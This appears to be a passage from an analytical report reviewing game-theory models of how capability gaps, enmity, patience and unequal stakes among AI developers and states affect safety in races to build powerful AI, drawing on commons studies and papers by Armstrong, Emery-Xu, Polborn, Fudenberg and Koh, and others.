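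A leading AI developer resembles a farmer at the head of an irrigation canal in one way. If a leader can advance without its followers' cooperation, it has less reason to bargain with them. But the farmer's position is permanent and doesn't have to be won in a race, so these studies cannot show how a developer behaves when a rival might overtake it.

Forest studies give less clear results. Varughese and Ostrom (2001), in *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, studied 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found that differences among members were a weak predictor of how much the group did together. Good rules could overcome these differences if the people who controlled rule-making stood to benefit from the collective effort. Adhikari and Lovett (2006), in *Institutions and collective action*, also found no clear effect in Nepal. Nagendra (2011), in *Heterogeneity and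 Collective Action for Forest Management*, reports a wider disagreement in which theory, mostly about economic differences, tends to find that differences help collective action, while field research finds that they hinder it.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI developers. Villagers share customs and can shame a neighbour who cheats. Inequality may do part of its harm by weakening those ties, which rival companies hardly have. The surveys also miss communities whose irrigation schemes collapsed before researchers arrived, so they may understate the damage. But Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson warn against extending their conclusions to global commons, where very powerful actors might make cooperation easier. The field evidence is a reason to doubt that inequality generally helps, but we cannot infer from it the size or even the direction of the effect among a handful of AI developers.

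### Unequal patience in the fish war

The models so far cover one or two periods. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) studies two countries that share a fish population indefinitely. Each country decides how much to catch, knowing that their catches determine how many fish there will be next year and that the other country is making the same calculation. A country that leaves a fish in the sea gives up the whole fish but shares its offspring with its rival. Both therefore catch more than they would under a joint plan.

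A simplified version, again only an illustration, shows the effect of unequal patience. The fish that remain after each year's catch multiply by a fixed factor, and a country's gain is the logarithm of its catch. Each country has a discount factor *b*, the value it puts today on a gain of 1 next year, so a more patient country has a higher *b*.

With logarithmic gains, a country's best catch is always a fixed fraction of the fish that remain after both have finished. To find the fraction, compare the gain from one more fish now with the loss from a smaller stock in every later year. Those later losses have a combined weight of *b* + *b*² + *b*³ and so on, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *b*). The country does best when its catch is (1 − *b*)/*b* times what remains. If the catches and the remainder must add up to the whole stock, the share left each year is

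1 / (1 + the sum of (1 − *b*)/*b* over all users).

Two countries with discount factors of 0.875 each take about 11.1 percent of the stock and leave 77.8 percent. If one has a factor of 0.95 and the other 0.80, which keeps the average the same, the patient country takes 4.0 percent, the impatient one takes 19.2 percent, and they leave 76.8 percent.

A difference of one percentage point can determine whether the stock survives. If the remaining fish multiply by 1.29 each year, the equal pair's stock grows by about 0.3 percent a year and is 18 percent larger after 50 years. The unequal pair's stock shrinks by about 1 percent a year and falls to 61 percent of its original size over the same period.

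That contrast exaggerates the importance of inequality, because the growth factor of 1.29 puts the two cases on either side of the break-even point. A joint plan with a discount factor of 0.875 would leave 87.5 percent. Separate decisions by equally patient countries lower that share by almost ten percentage points, and unequal patience lowers it by one more.

Even that one point depends on how we measure patience. The fraction (1 − *b*)/*b* is the country's annual discount rate, so the share left depends only on the sum of the two rates. The equal pair's rates are 14.3 percent each, and the unequal pair's are 5.3 and 25 percent, which add up to slightly more. If we made the rates unequal but kept their sum the same, the share left would not change, so unequal patience is not harmful in itself in this model.

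Capacity has a larger effect. If the impatient country had only enough boats to catch a tenth of the stock each year, the patient one would take 4.5 percent and the two would leave 85.5 percent. The stock would then grow by 10 percent a year. As with unequal stakes, the outcome depends heavily on whether the less careful user can also take as much as it wants.

Two features of the fish war limit how well it applies to AI. The stock grows in proportion to what remains, whereas the safety threshold need not rise more slowly when the margin is small. The countries also respond only to the current stock, not to each other's past conduct. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, removes the second restriction and gives conditions under which users can then reach an efficient outcome.

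A lake that tips suddenly into a polluted state resembles a safety threshold more than a smoothly growing fish stock does. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, found that users of such a lake can come close to the cooperative outcome even when each acts in its own interest. The users in their model are identical, so the result doesn't show what happens when one of them has less to lose from pollution.

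### When one careful group is not enough

So far each user has been a single decision-maker. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, consider whole populations that draw on the same resource. In one "responsible" population, the authorities reward people for light use when the resource runs low. In the other, "greedy" populations, people always gain more from heavy use, so everyone eventually uses the resource heavily.

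The resource recovers at a certain rate if everyone in the responsible population holds back. If the greedy populations together extract faster than that, the resource collapses whatever the responsible population does. If they extract more slowly, the resource may survive, but only if the responsible population's policy is strong enough.

An example shows how it can fail below the limit. Let the recovery rate be 1, and let the responsible population extract at a rate of 0.4 if all its members use the resource heavily. If the greedy populations extract 0.6, about 71 percent of the responsible population must hold back to keep the resource steady. Suppose that when the resource is almost gone, a person who holds back earns 1 more than a heavy user when dealing with heavy users, but 0.5 less when dealing with others who hold back. Holding back is then the better choice only while fewer than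 two-thirds of the population do it, so the population can't reach 71 percent and the resource collapses. With these numbers, the greedy populations can destroy the resource by extracting a little over half of what it could replace.

A country that slowed its own AI labs while foreign labs raced could face the same problem. As the foreign labs sped up, more of its own labs would have to hold back, and each would be more tempted to leave that to the others. A policy that was sufficient when the country acted alone might fail as foreign competition grew, well before that competition became impossible to offset.

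Vahmian and Paarporn then let the authorities in each greedy population choose how much to extract. A ruined resource yields nothing, so the authorities have some reason for restraint, and in the equilibrium that the paper studies, they stop short of destroying it. As the number of greedy populations grows, the outcome depends on the responsible population. If its members still gain from holding back when everyone around them is also holding back, the resource settles above zero, at about 9 percent of a full stock with one set of values from the paper. Otherwise, it dwindles towards nothing. In other equilibria, the resource collapses because the greedy populations extract so much that none could save it by stopping alone.

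The paper's result is about unequal willingness to hold back. All the greedy populations in its equilibrium extract the same amount, and Vahmian and Paarporn leave the effect of differences in their size for later work.

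## Work out how a lead changes safety in a single race

Unlike fishers and farmers who share a resource, AI developers may win a prize for finishing first. Being ahead can therefore affect safety even when every developer has the same stake in avoiding a disaster. In the simplest case, developers race only once, and each decides how careful to be before the race begins.

### Capability, safety and enmity

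Several later papers start from the model that Armstrong and colleagues released in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because only the winner runs its system.

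A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be low even between unfriendly firms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first brings only a modest advantage.

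The teams in this model differ in capacity, *c*, which the same paper describes as how quickly a firm could build the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. In a single race, the team with the greatest capacity leads. All teams have the same enmity and lose the same amount in a disaster, so their stakes are equal.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, and full safety takes one unit. If full safety would take ten months, a capability gap, *G*, of 0.3 is a head start of three months.

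### Why the leader's safety rises with the gap

Suppose that two labs know each other's capability and that the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower starts *G* behind, so it can finish first only with a safety level below *s* − *G*. If it does this, its AI succeeds with a probability just under *s* − *G*, which is also its payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

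*s* − *G* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *G*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *G*/*e* and still win. If it went higher, the follower would cut its own safety and overtake. The leader has no reason to go lower, because it is already certain to win and would only add danger. When *G* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be fully safe.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6. The follower gets half of that, 0.3, by staying behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would also bring its payoff below 0.3, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the follower would get 0.4 by staying behind and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

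On the ten-month scale, the leader spends six months on safety although its head start is only three. It can do so because the follower also fears a disaster and will spend at least three months on safety. The table gives the leader's safety for other values.

| Capability gap | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
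| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A wider lead increases safety at every level of enmity, until safety reaches its maximum. This also holds when total capability stays fixed. With an enmity of 0.5, two labs that each have a capability of 1 take no precautions, and a disaster is certain. If their capabilities are instead 1.15 and 0.85, the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

### What the labs know about each other

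Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. They assume that each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ makes differences in capability matter more relative to the one unit a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety, μ/(*en*). A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also adds danger in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *c* chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so stronger teams are more careful. If every capability is public, the leader chooses *G*/*e* as before, and in all three cases safety is capped at 1.

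Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in each row. Which of the other two is worse depends on how a careless winner arises. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is careless only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is careless if a rival is close behind, however strong both are.

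When capabilities are public, a third or fourth team affects the leader's safety only if it changes the gap between the top two. Extra teams are dangerous because they make a close race more likely. The average gap is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

In this model, even the smallest advantage decides the race. The online essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* compares the payoffs to a cliff, because a team can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety. The team will always think that gain is worth the slight increase in danger.

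The essay then lets the chance of winning change smoothly, which leads to a different rule. A developer should move resources out of safety only if the proportional fall in its chance of success, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than its enmity, the proportional loss it would suffer if the rival won. Suppose a lab has an even chance of winning and both labs' systems would succeed with probability 0.8. By moving some staff, it could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent, a gain of 2 percent, and lower its chance of success from 80 to 79 percent, a loss of 1.25 percent. The ratio is about 0.63, so the move is worthwhile only if enmity is higher than that. Two evenly matched labs with lower enmity would keep their chance of success at 0.8, whereas in the original model they would abandon safety altogether.

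*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Two states race for a military technology, and a parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how strongly a lead in performance affects who wins. The odds that one state beats the other are *e*^(*mk*) to 1, where *k* is its lead in performance (capability minus safety) and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the capability gap divided by enmity, as in the original model.

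More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a given cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. They suggest that the atomic bomb race became more decisive between 1939 and 1942, as estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed became more precise.

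Learning about a rival can then raise or lower safety. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close "drastically reduce safety to win". In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At lower values, a small cut in safety helps even a close rival too little to be worthwhile.

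Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. In the satellite race, new information increased the American effort. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed an advanced Soviet programme when the Americans were close behind, and President Eisenhower gave their own satellite project a higher priority. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model and do not test it. They also give clearer evidence of how hard the states raced than of how much safety they gave up.

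So far the follower's carelessness has done no harm, because only the winner runs its system, but the follower can be very careless. In the most decisive races, its safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is again the enmity. If enmity is 0.9 and the leader is fully safe, the follower's safety is only 0.1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider races in which both states run dangerous tests. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety, and the risk grows as the loser's weight rises from zero to a half. Each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but now protect against only part of the danger. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and the weights are equal, each chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety counted, provided that neither is at the maximum.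 A wide lead is thus more reassuring if only the most capable system is dangerous than if less capable ones are dangerous too.

### More firms, and more resources for each firm

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or surpass people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. When more firms compete, they shift resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to prove disastrous.

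The paper finds that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the authors, explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser, a disaster is worth −400 to each, and whoever builds AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Building AGI then has an expected value of −50 for the builder. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm's expected value is −190 if it stays out and −120 if it races with an even chance of winning.

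Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as on capability, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A possible explanation is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to bring it forward, but doing so matters less when AGI is coming soon anyway, which leaves more for safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI has some reason to delay it, and that reason also weakens as AGI gets closer.

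Doubling every lab's compute is different from doubling only the leader's, so we can't infer from the change of sign whether a lead is safe.

### When the least careful developer sets the danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a race in which every developer ends up with a product, instead of assuming that only one developer's system ever runs. Looser restrictions make a product more powerful. If the least restricted product exceeds some unknown limit, a disaster ruins everyone. Otherwise, the developers compete for a prize, and more powerful products have a better chance of winning it.

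The danger depends only on the least strict developer, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without reducing the danger. In equilibrium, all developers therefore adopt the same restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others. The developer that values winning most determines how loose those restrictions are.

Inequality in how much developers value winning is harmful here. Polborn's condition for an equilibrium is that loosening restrictions slightly further must be dangerous enough to deter the developer that most wants to win. If two developers each value winning half as much as avoiding a disaster, and the prize responds moderately to strength, loosening by 1 percent must reduce the chance of avoiding a disaster by at least 0.10 percent. If one values winning 0.1 times as much as avoiding a disaster and the other 0.9 times, the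 average is the same, but the required reduction rises to about 0.155 percent. When danger increases as restrictions loosen, the unequal pair will therefore loosen them further before stopping.

Polborn, who also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, gets a different result here for the number of developers. With five developers that each value winning half as much as avoiding a disaster, the figure falls from 0.10 to about 0.07 percent, because a small gain in strength is less likely to change who wins. Two rivals are the worst case when they value winning less than avoiding a disaster. The model does not cover a lead, because all developers with the same restrictions are equally strong.

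### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Even a developer who greatly fears disaster may accept some risk to win a race. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity by igniting the atmosphere. Someone who held to that view would accept no extra danger for the sake of winning, but Compton later agreed to proceed, after calculations put the chance of ignition slightly below three in a million.

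The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports the objection. If a disaster is twenty times as bad as losing, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.05, a head start of half a month is enough for ten months of safety work. But without a head start, developers take no precautions even when enmity is this low.

The usual reply is that fear removes a developer's reason to race when it is alone, but not when it has a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competition makes firms deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. In Polborn's model, developers drop every restriction if strength is decisive enough, even when they value winning very little compared with survival.

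This reply assumes that the rival will race, and whether a developer should assume that depends on the kind of game it is in. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The introductory example of two equal labs stopped being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster rose from 20 to 40 percent. A lead makes another kind of game possible. The next table keeps the invented payoffs of 100 for winning, −100 for losing and −400 for a disaster, but gives the leader a 75 percent chance of winning if both developers race. If neither races, both get zero.

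| Chance of disaster | Either one, racing alone | Leader, if both race | Follower, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 27.5 | −67.5 |
| 15% | 25 | −17.5 | −102.5 |
| 30% | −50 | −85 | −155 |

At 5 percent, the leader does better in a race than under mutual restraint, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforceable agreement. At 15 percent, both developers would prefer mutual restraint, but each would gain by breaking it, which is the prisoner's dilemma. At 30 percent, neither would race unless it expected the other to. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which restraint depends more on trust than on punishment.

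With these payoffs, the leader prefers mutual restraint to a race once the chance of disaster exceeds about 11 percent, and the prisoner's dilemma ends at 20 percent. Two equal developers would prefer mutual restraint at any chance above zero, so in this example a lead is an obstacle to agreement when the danger is small. It doesn't affect the temptation to break an agreement, because either developer would be certain to win if it raced alone.

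Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the claim that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, which they say underlies the case for racing. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. A model from the research institute RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that counting cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

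Much of this disagreement is about the size of the danger, which can't be determined from a model. The executives' statements don't settle it either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed. If they were sincere, they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but players in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt have that preference. To tell which game they are in, we would need to know whether they would keep to a pause if they could break it unnoticed.

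### Payoffs and capabilities that nobody knows in advance

A lead also protects less if the leader overestimates how much its rival fears a disaster. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, believes the follower's enmity is 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the follower's enmity is actually 0.75, the follower will overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70 percent, compared with 60 percent if the leader had known the follower's true enmity and chosen 0.4.

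Rivals may also differ in how bad a disaster would be for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A careful state chooses less safety against a careless rival than against another careful one, so one state's low stake in avoiding disaster reduces the precautions of both.

The assumption that capability is fixed matters more for the shared safety margin. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster depends on the winner's precautions, not on its system's capability. A leader at 10 with a follower at 6 is safer in that model than two developers at 8, because the leader has more time for precautions. But as the earlier comparison showed, only the unequal pair has a developer above a safety threshold of 8. The models show that a lead gives a developer room to be careful, but they don't cover how it got the lead. If it did so by racing,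 it may have used up the shared safety margin before it had any time to spare.

Developers who choose only once also cannot respond to each other's progress. If they could, a follower could catch up, or a leader could slow down in return for restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others (2021) in which the race unfolds over time. In that model, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

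## Follow leader and follower over time

In a continuing race, a leader that slows down gives its follower time to catch up, so whether slowing benefits the leader depends on what the follower does next. Fudenberg and Koh study this choice in a game where two firms can change speed at any moment. The firms are unequal in position, since one may be ahead, but both have the same top speed. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

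### Speeds, profits and the threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold rises at speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, and a firm that paces develops at *g*. Development costs nothing. A firm's profit grows at rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *b* with its rival's, and *a* is larger than *b*. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at *a* − *b*. If both pace, it grows at only *g*(*a* − *b*), but they face no hazard while they are on the threshold.

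When the hazard is constant, one formula gives the value of all these paths. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* + λ − *k*), where *r* is the discount rate and λ is the hazard. Raising the hazard therefore lowers a firm's value exactly as raising the discount rate by the same amount would.

In the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh construct, neither firm saves any of the shared margin below the threshold. The leader races until it reaches the threshold, then either stays there or keeps racing. A leader that starts one unit below the threshold reaches it after 1/(1 − *g*) units of time, however far behind the follower is. The capability gap affects only what the leader does once it gets there.

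### Two cutoffs and three regimes

The hazard may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare different hazard patterns using the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing forever from the threshold would have the same value as it has under the actual pattern.

Suppose both firms are on the threshold and each will do what the other does. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) and racing is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (*a* − *b*)), so pacing is better when λ exceeds the lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

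Now suppose the leader faces a rival that always races. The leader's profit grows at *ga* − *b* if it paces and at *a* − *b* if it races. Pacing is better only once λ exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*, the upper cutoff. This cutoff is higher because the leader gives up growth and the rival shows no restraint in return.

In the paper's main example, *a* is 2, *b* is 1, the discount rate is 3 and *g* is 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are in equilibrium |
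|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails because either firm can race alone and do at least as well as if both raced. Two tied firms that race here are not over-using the margin by the developers' own standard, since both prefer racing to pacing. Between the cutoffs, both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to, so racing does over-use the margin.

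A faster-rising threshold favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the hazard is constant, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also favours pacing, but only if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm cares more about the greater danger later in the race. More profitable capability discourages it. Doubling both *a* and *b* doubles the hazard that firms will tolerate before they pace.

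These equilibria assume that firms respond only to current positions. If firms can also respond to past conduct and are patient enough, both can do better than pacing by taking turns to advance. One firm moves ahead into the danger zone and later lets the other do the same. But this exposes everyone to a hazard that pacing avoids.

### Why the leader waits or races

In the paper's example, the leader is on the threshold at 0.20, the follower is at 0.10, and the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the two cutoffs. If the leader paces and the follower races, the follower closes the gap at a speed of 0.5 and catches up after 0.2 units of time.

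The leader's choice between racing and slowing down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader for each unit of its current profit. Slowing until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 if the follower never stops racing and the leader then races too. If the follower will pace once it draws level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 by the paper's formulas.

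The units of time in the example are arbitrary. If one unit is 12 years, then the firms discount the future at 25 percent a year, the leader is 1.2 years ahead, the effective hazard is 7.5 percent a year, and the cutoffs are about 4 and 8 percent a year.

A larger gap makes waiting less attractive to the leader, because its lead shrinks for longer before joint pacing begins. Waiting is also less attractive when the frontier is already above the threshold, because the hazard continues until the threshold reaches the frontier. The next table shows the results of the paper's formulas for a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold.

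| Capability gap, *G* | Greatest distance above safety, *D*, at which the leader waits |
|---|---|
| 0 (tied firms) | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 |
| 0.29 | 0 |

A leader with a gap above about 0.29 races forever, even if it starts exactly on the threshold. At a hazard of 0.7, it waits there only if the gap is at most 0.10, and at a hazard of 1.0 or more it waits there whatever the gap. Unequal positions therefore make no difference on the threshold when the hazard is high enough, but between the cutoffs they can make a leader race forever when it would otherwise have waited.

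If the hazard rises gradually with distance above the threshold, the leader may instead race a little further and then pause. The first steps add little danger and permanently raise its profit, so it stops only when the added risk of another step would outweigh the gain. In the paper's example of this path, the threshold rises at 0.9, almost as fast as a firm can race. The follower catches up during the pause, both firms wait for the threshold to reach them, and then they pace together. When the full hazard applies as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, even the first step is dangerous, so the leader either waits at once or races forever.

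### When the follower is also slower

Equal top speeds are a strong assumption when one lab has several times the compute of another. In the following illustration, which is not in the paper, the follower has a top speed *m* below *g*, and the hazard is constant. This follower can never catch a leader that paces. Suppose it always develops at full speed, because this raises its profit without moving the frontier.

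The leader's profit grows at *ga* − *mb* if it paces and at *a* − *mb* if it races. The follower's speed affects both rates equally, so the leader paces only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)*a*. With the example's numbers, two equal firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.5 or higher, but this leader paces only at 1.0 or higher. At a hazard of 0.9 and with *m* at 0.3, the leader races, because racing is worth 0.455 (1/2.2) and pacing is worth 0.435 (1/2.3).

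This result assumes that the follower offers nothing in return. It could offer to slow down, which would protect the leader's profit even though the follower is no threat to the lead. Comparing the leader's two paths again gives a general rule. The leader paces if the hazard is at least

*a* × (the leader's slowdown) − *b* × (the follower's slowdown),

where each slowdown is the difference between a firm's top speed and its speed under the agreement. The table applies the rule to a leader with a top speed of 1 that slows to 0.5.

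| Follower's top speed | Its speed while the leader paces | Hazard from which the leader paces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Under Gan's assumption about compute and pace, the speed of 0.58 means the leader has three times the follower's research compute, and a speed of 0.3 means it has about eleven times as much.

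A slow follower can therefore offer the leader only a little by slowing down. If it slows from 0.3 to 0.2, the leader is just willing to pace at a hazard of 0.9. The follower's own value also rises, from 0.233 with a racing leader to 0.323 with a pacing one. If its top speed were only 0.1, it would have to stop completely for the same result. Each firm must also notice quickly if the other speeds up, since Fudenberg and Koh show that slow detection makes pacing harder to sustain.

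The effect is greater when total compute stays fixed. Suppose two firms with equal compute each have a top speed of 1, and a transfer gives one three-quarters of the total. That firm's top speed rises to about 1.22 and the other's falls to about 0.71. The hazard needed for them to pace together from a tie rises from 0.5 to about 1.24, because the stronger firm now gives up more by slowing and the weaker one gives up less.

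Inequality in what firms gain from capability has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh let profits differ between firms in the case where both can threaten to race forever after a breach. As long as the hazard is low enough to make that threat credible, two tied firms can sustain pacing only if each prefers it to mutual racing, so the firm with more to gain from speed determines whether they can agree. Suppose *a* − *b* averages 1 across the two firms but is 1.4 for one and 0.6 for the other. If *g* is 0.5, the first firm will pace only if the hazard is at least 0.7, compared with 0.5 for two identical firms.

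In the single race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a wider lead let the leader take more precautions. That race has a finishing line, so a team sure to finish first gains nothing from extra speed. Here each advance adds to profit indefinitely, so a leader with no close rival still wants the next one. Whether a lead protects the shared margin therefore depends partly on whether AI development is more like a contest for one prize or a business in which better systems always earn more.

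### When a follower gambles

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower's systems are harmless while it is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), the follower can cause the disaster itself. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each is at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up in each period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows.

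More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that deploys a version one level below the best it can build takes less risk, because it understands that version better. A state at the top level of knowledge can win without any risk. Winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1. A disaster is worth −1 to both states.

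Suppose, as a simplified example, that a follower is certain to lose unless it gambles by deploying now. The gamble has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing. With an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and gambling −0.35, so the follower waits. With an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and gambling −0.5, so it gambles. If the follower reached the leader's level of knowledge, it could deploy the same version with perhaps a 5 percent chance of disaster.

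Catching up can therefore make the race safer. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this happens when the states are highly adversarial and the follower's capability is close enough to the leader's. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower holds back until it catches up, so a close race is riskier. The leader may respond to a reckless follower by deploying sooner, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

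When enmity is high, the most dangerous follower is one that has a real chance of winning, but only if it cuts corners on safety. A much weaker follower gives up. The dangerous follower resembles the mid-sized fisher, but its motive is fear of what its rival would do if it won.

Making the technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, each state deploys the most powerful version it can build if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to deploy their most powerful versions instead of waiting, which would raise the overall chance of disaster. Further safety improvements would then reduce it.

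Stafford and colleagues compare the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states could do worse if they failed to coordinate. They also assume that the probability of winning does not depend on how far ahead the rival is, apart from who gets the first chance to succeed in a given period. A follower that had to overcome an entrenched leader would have less reason to gamble.

### Whether gaps widen or close

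The comparison between equal and slow followers raises the question of whether a follower's disadvantage is likely to last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two economies competing in artificial general intelligence and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it and their computing hardware. In this model, the two sides differ mainly in capacity, since hardware and income determine how fast each can advance.

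The gaps between leader and followers tend to narrow as knowledge spreads, followers imitate, and the leader runs out of new places to use its systems. But better technology also encourages wider use, and wider use yields data and experience that improve the technology, which tends to widen the gaps. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if the product of the strengths of these two effects exceeds the product of the two rates at which the gaps would otherwise shrink.

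Suppose that the technology gap and the gap in use would each shrink by 14 percent a year on their own, halving in about five years, but that each unit of one gap adds 0.10 units a year to the other. If the two gaps start equal, both shrink at 4 percent a year. If each unit adds 0.18 instead, both grow at 4 percent a year. In the second case, the leader pulls away even though its knowledge continues to leak to the follower, and even without AI that can improve itself. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, the technology gap can widen even if the gap in use adds nothing to it.

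A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead. If the leader invests its higher income in chips and data centres faster than the follower can, it can run more systems, learn more from them and earn still more. Slow investment delays this and gives the follower time to respond. In Sytsma's simulations, which cover a wide range of assumptions, early leads fade in some cases and compound in others. The follower's efforts to catch up achieve much more if they start while the gap is small.

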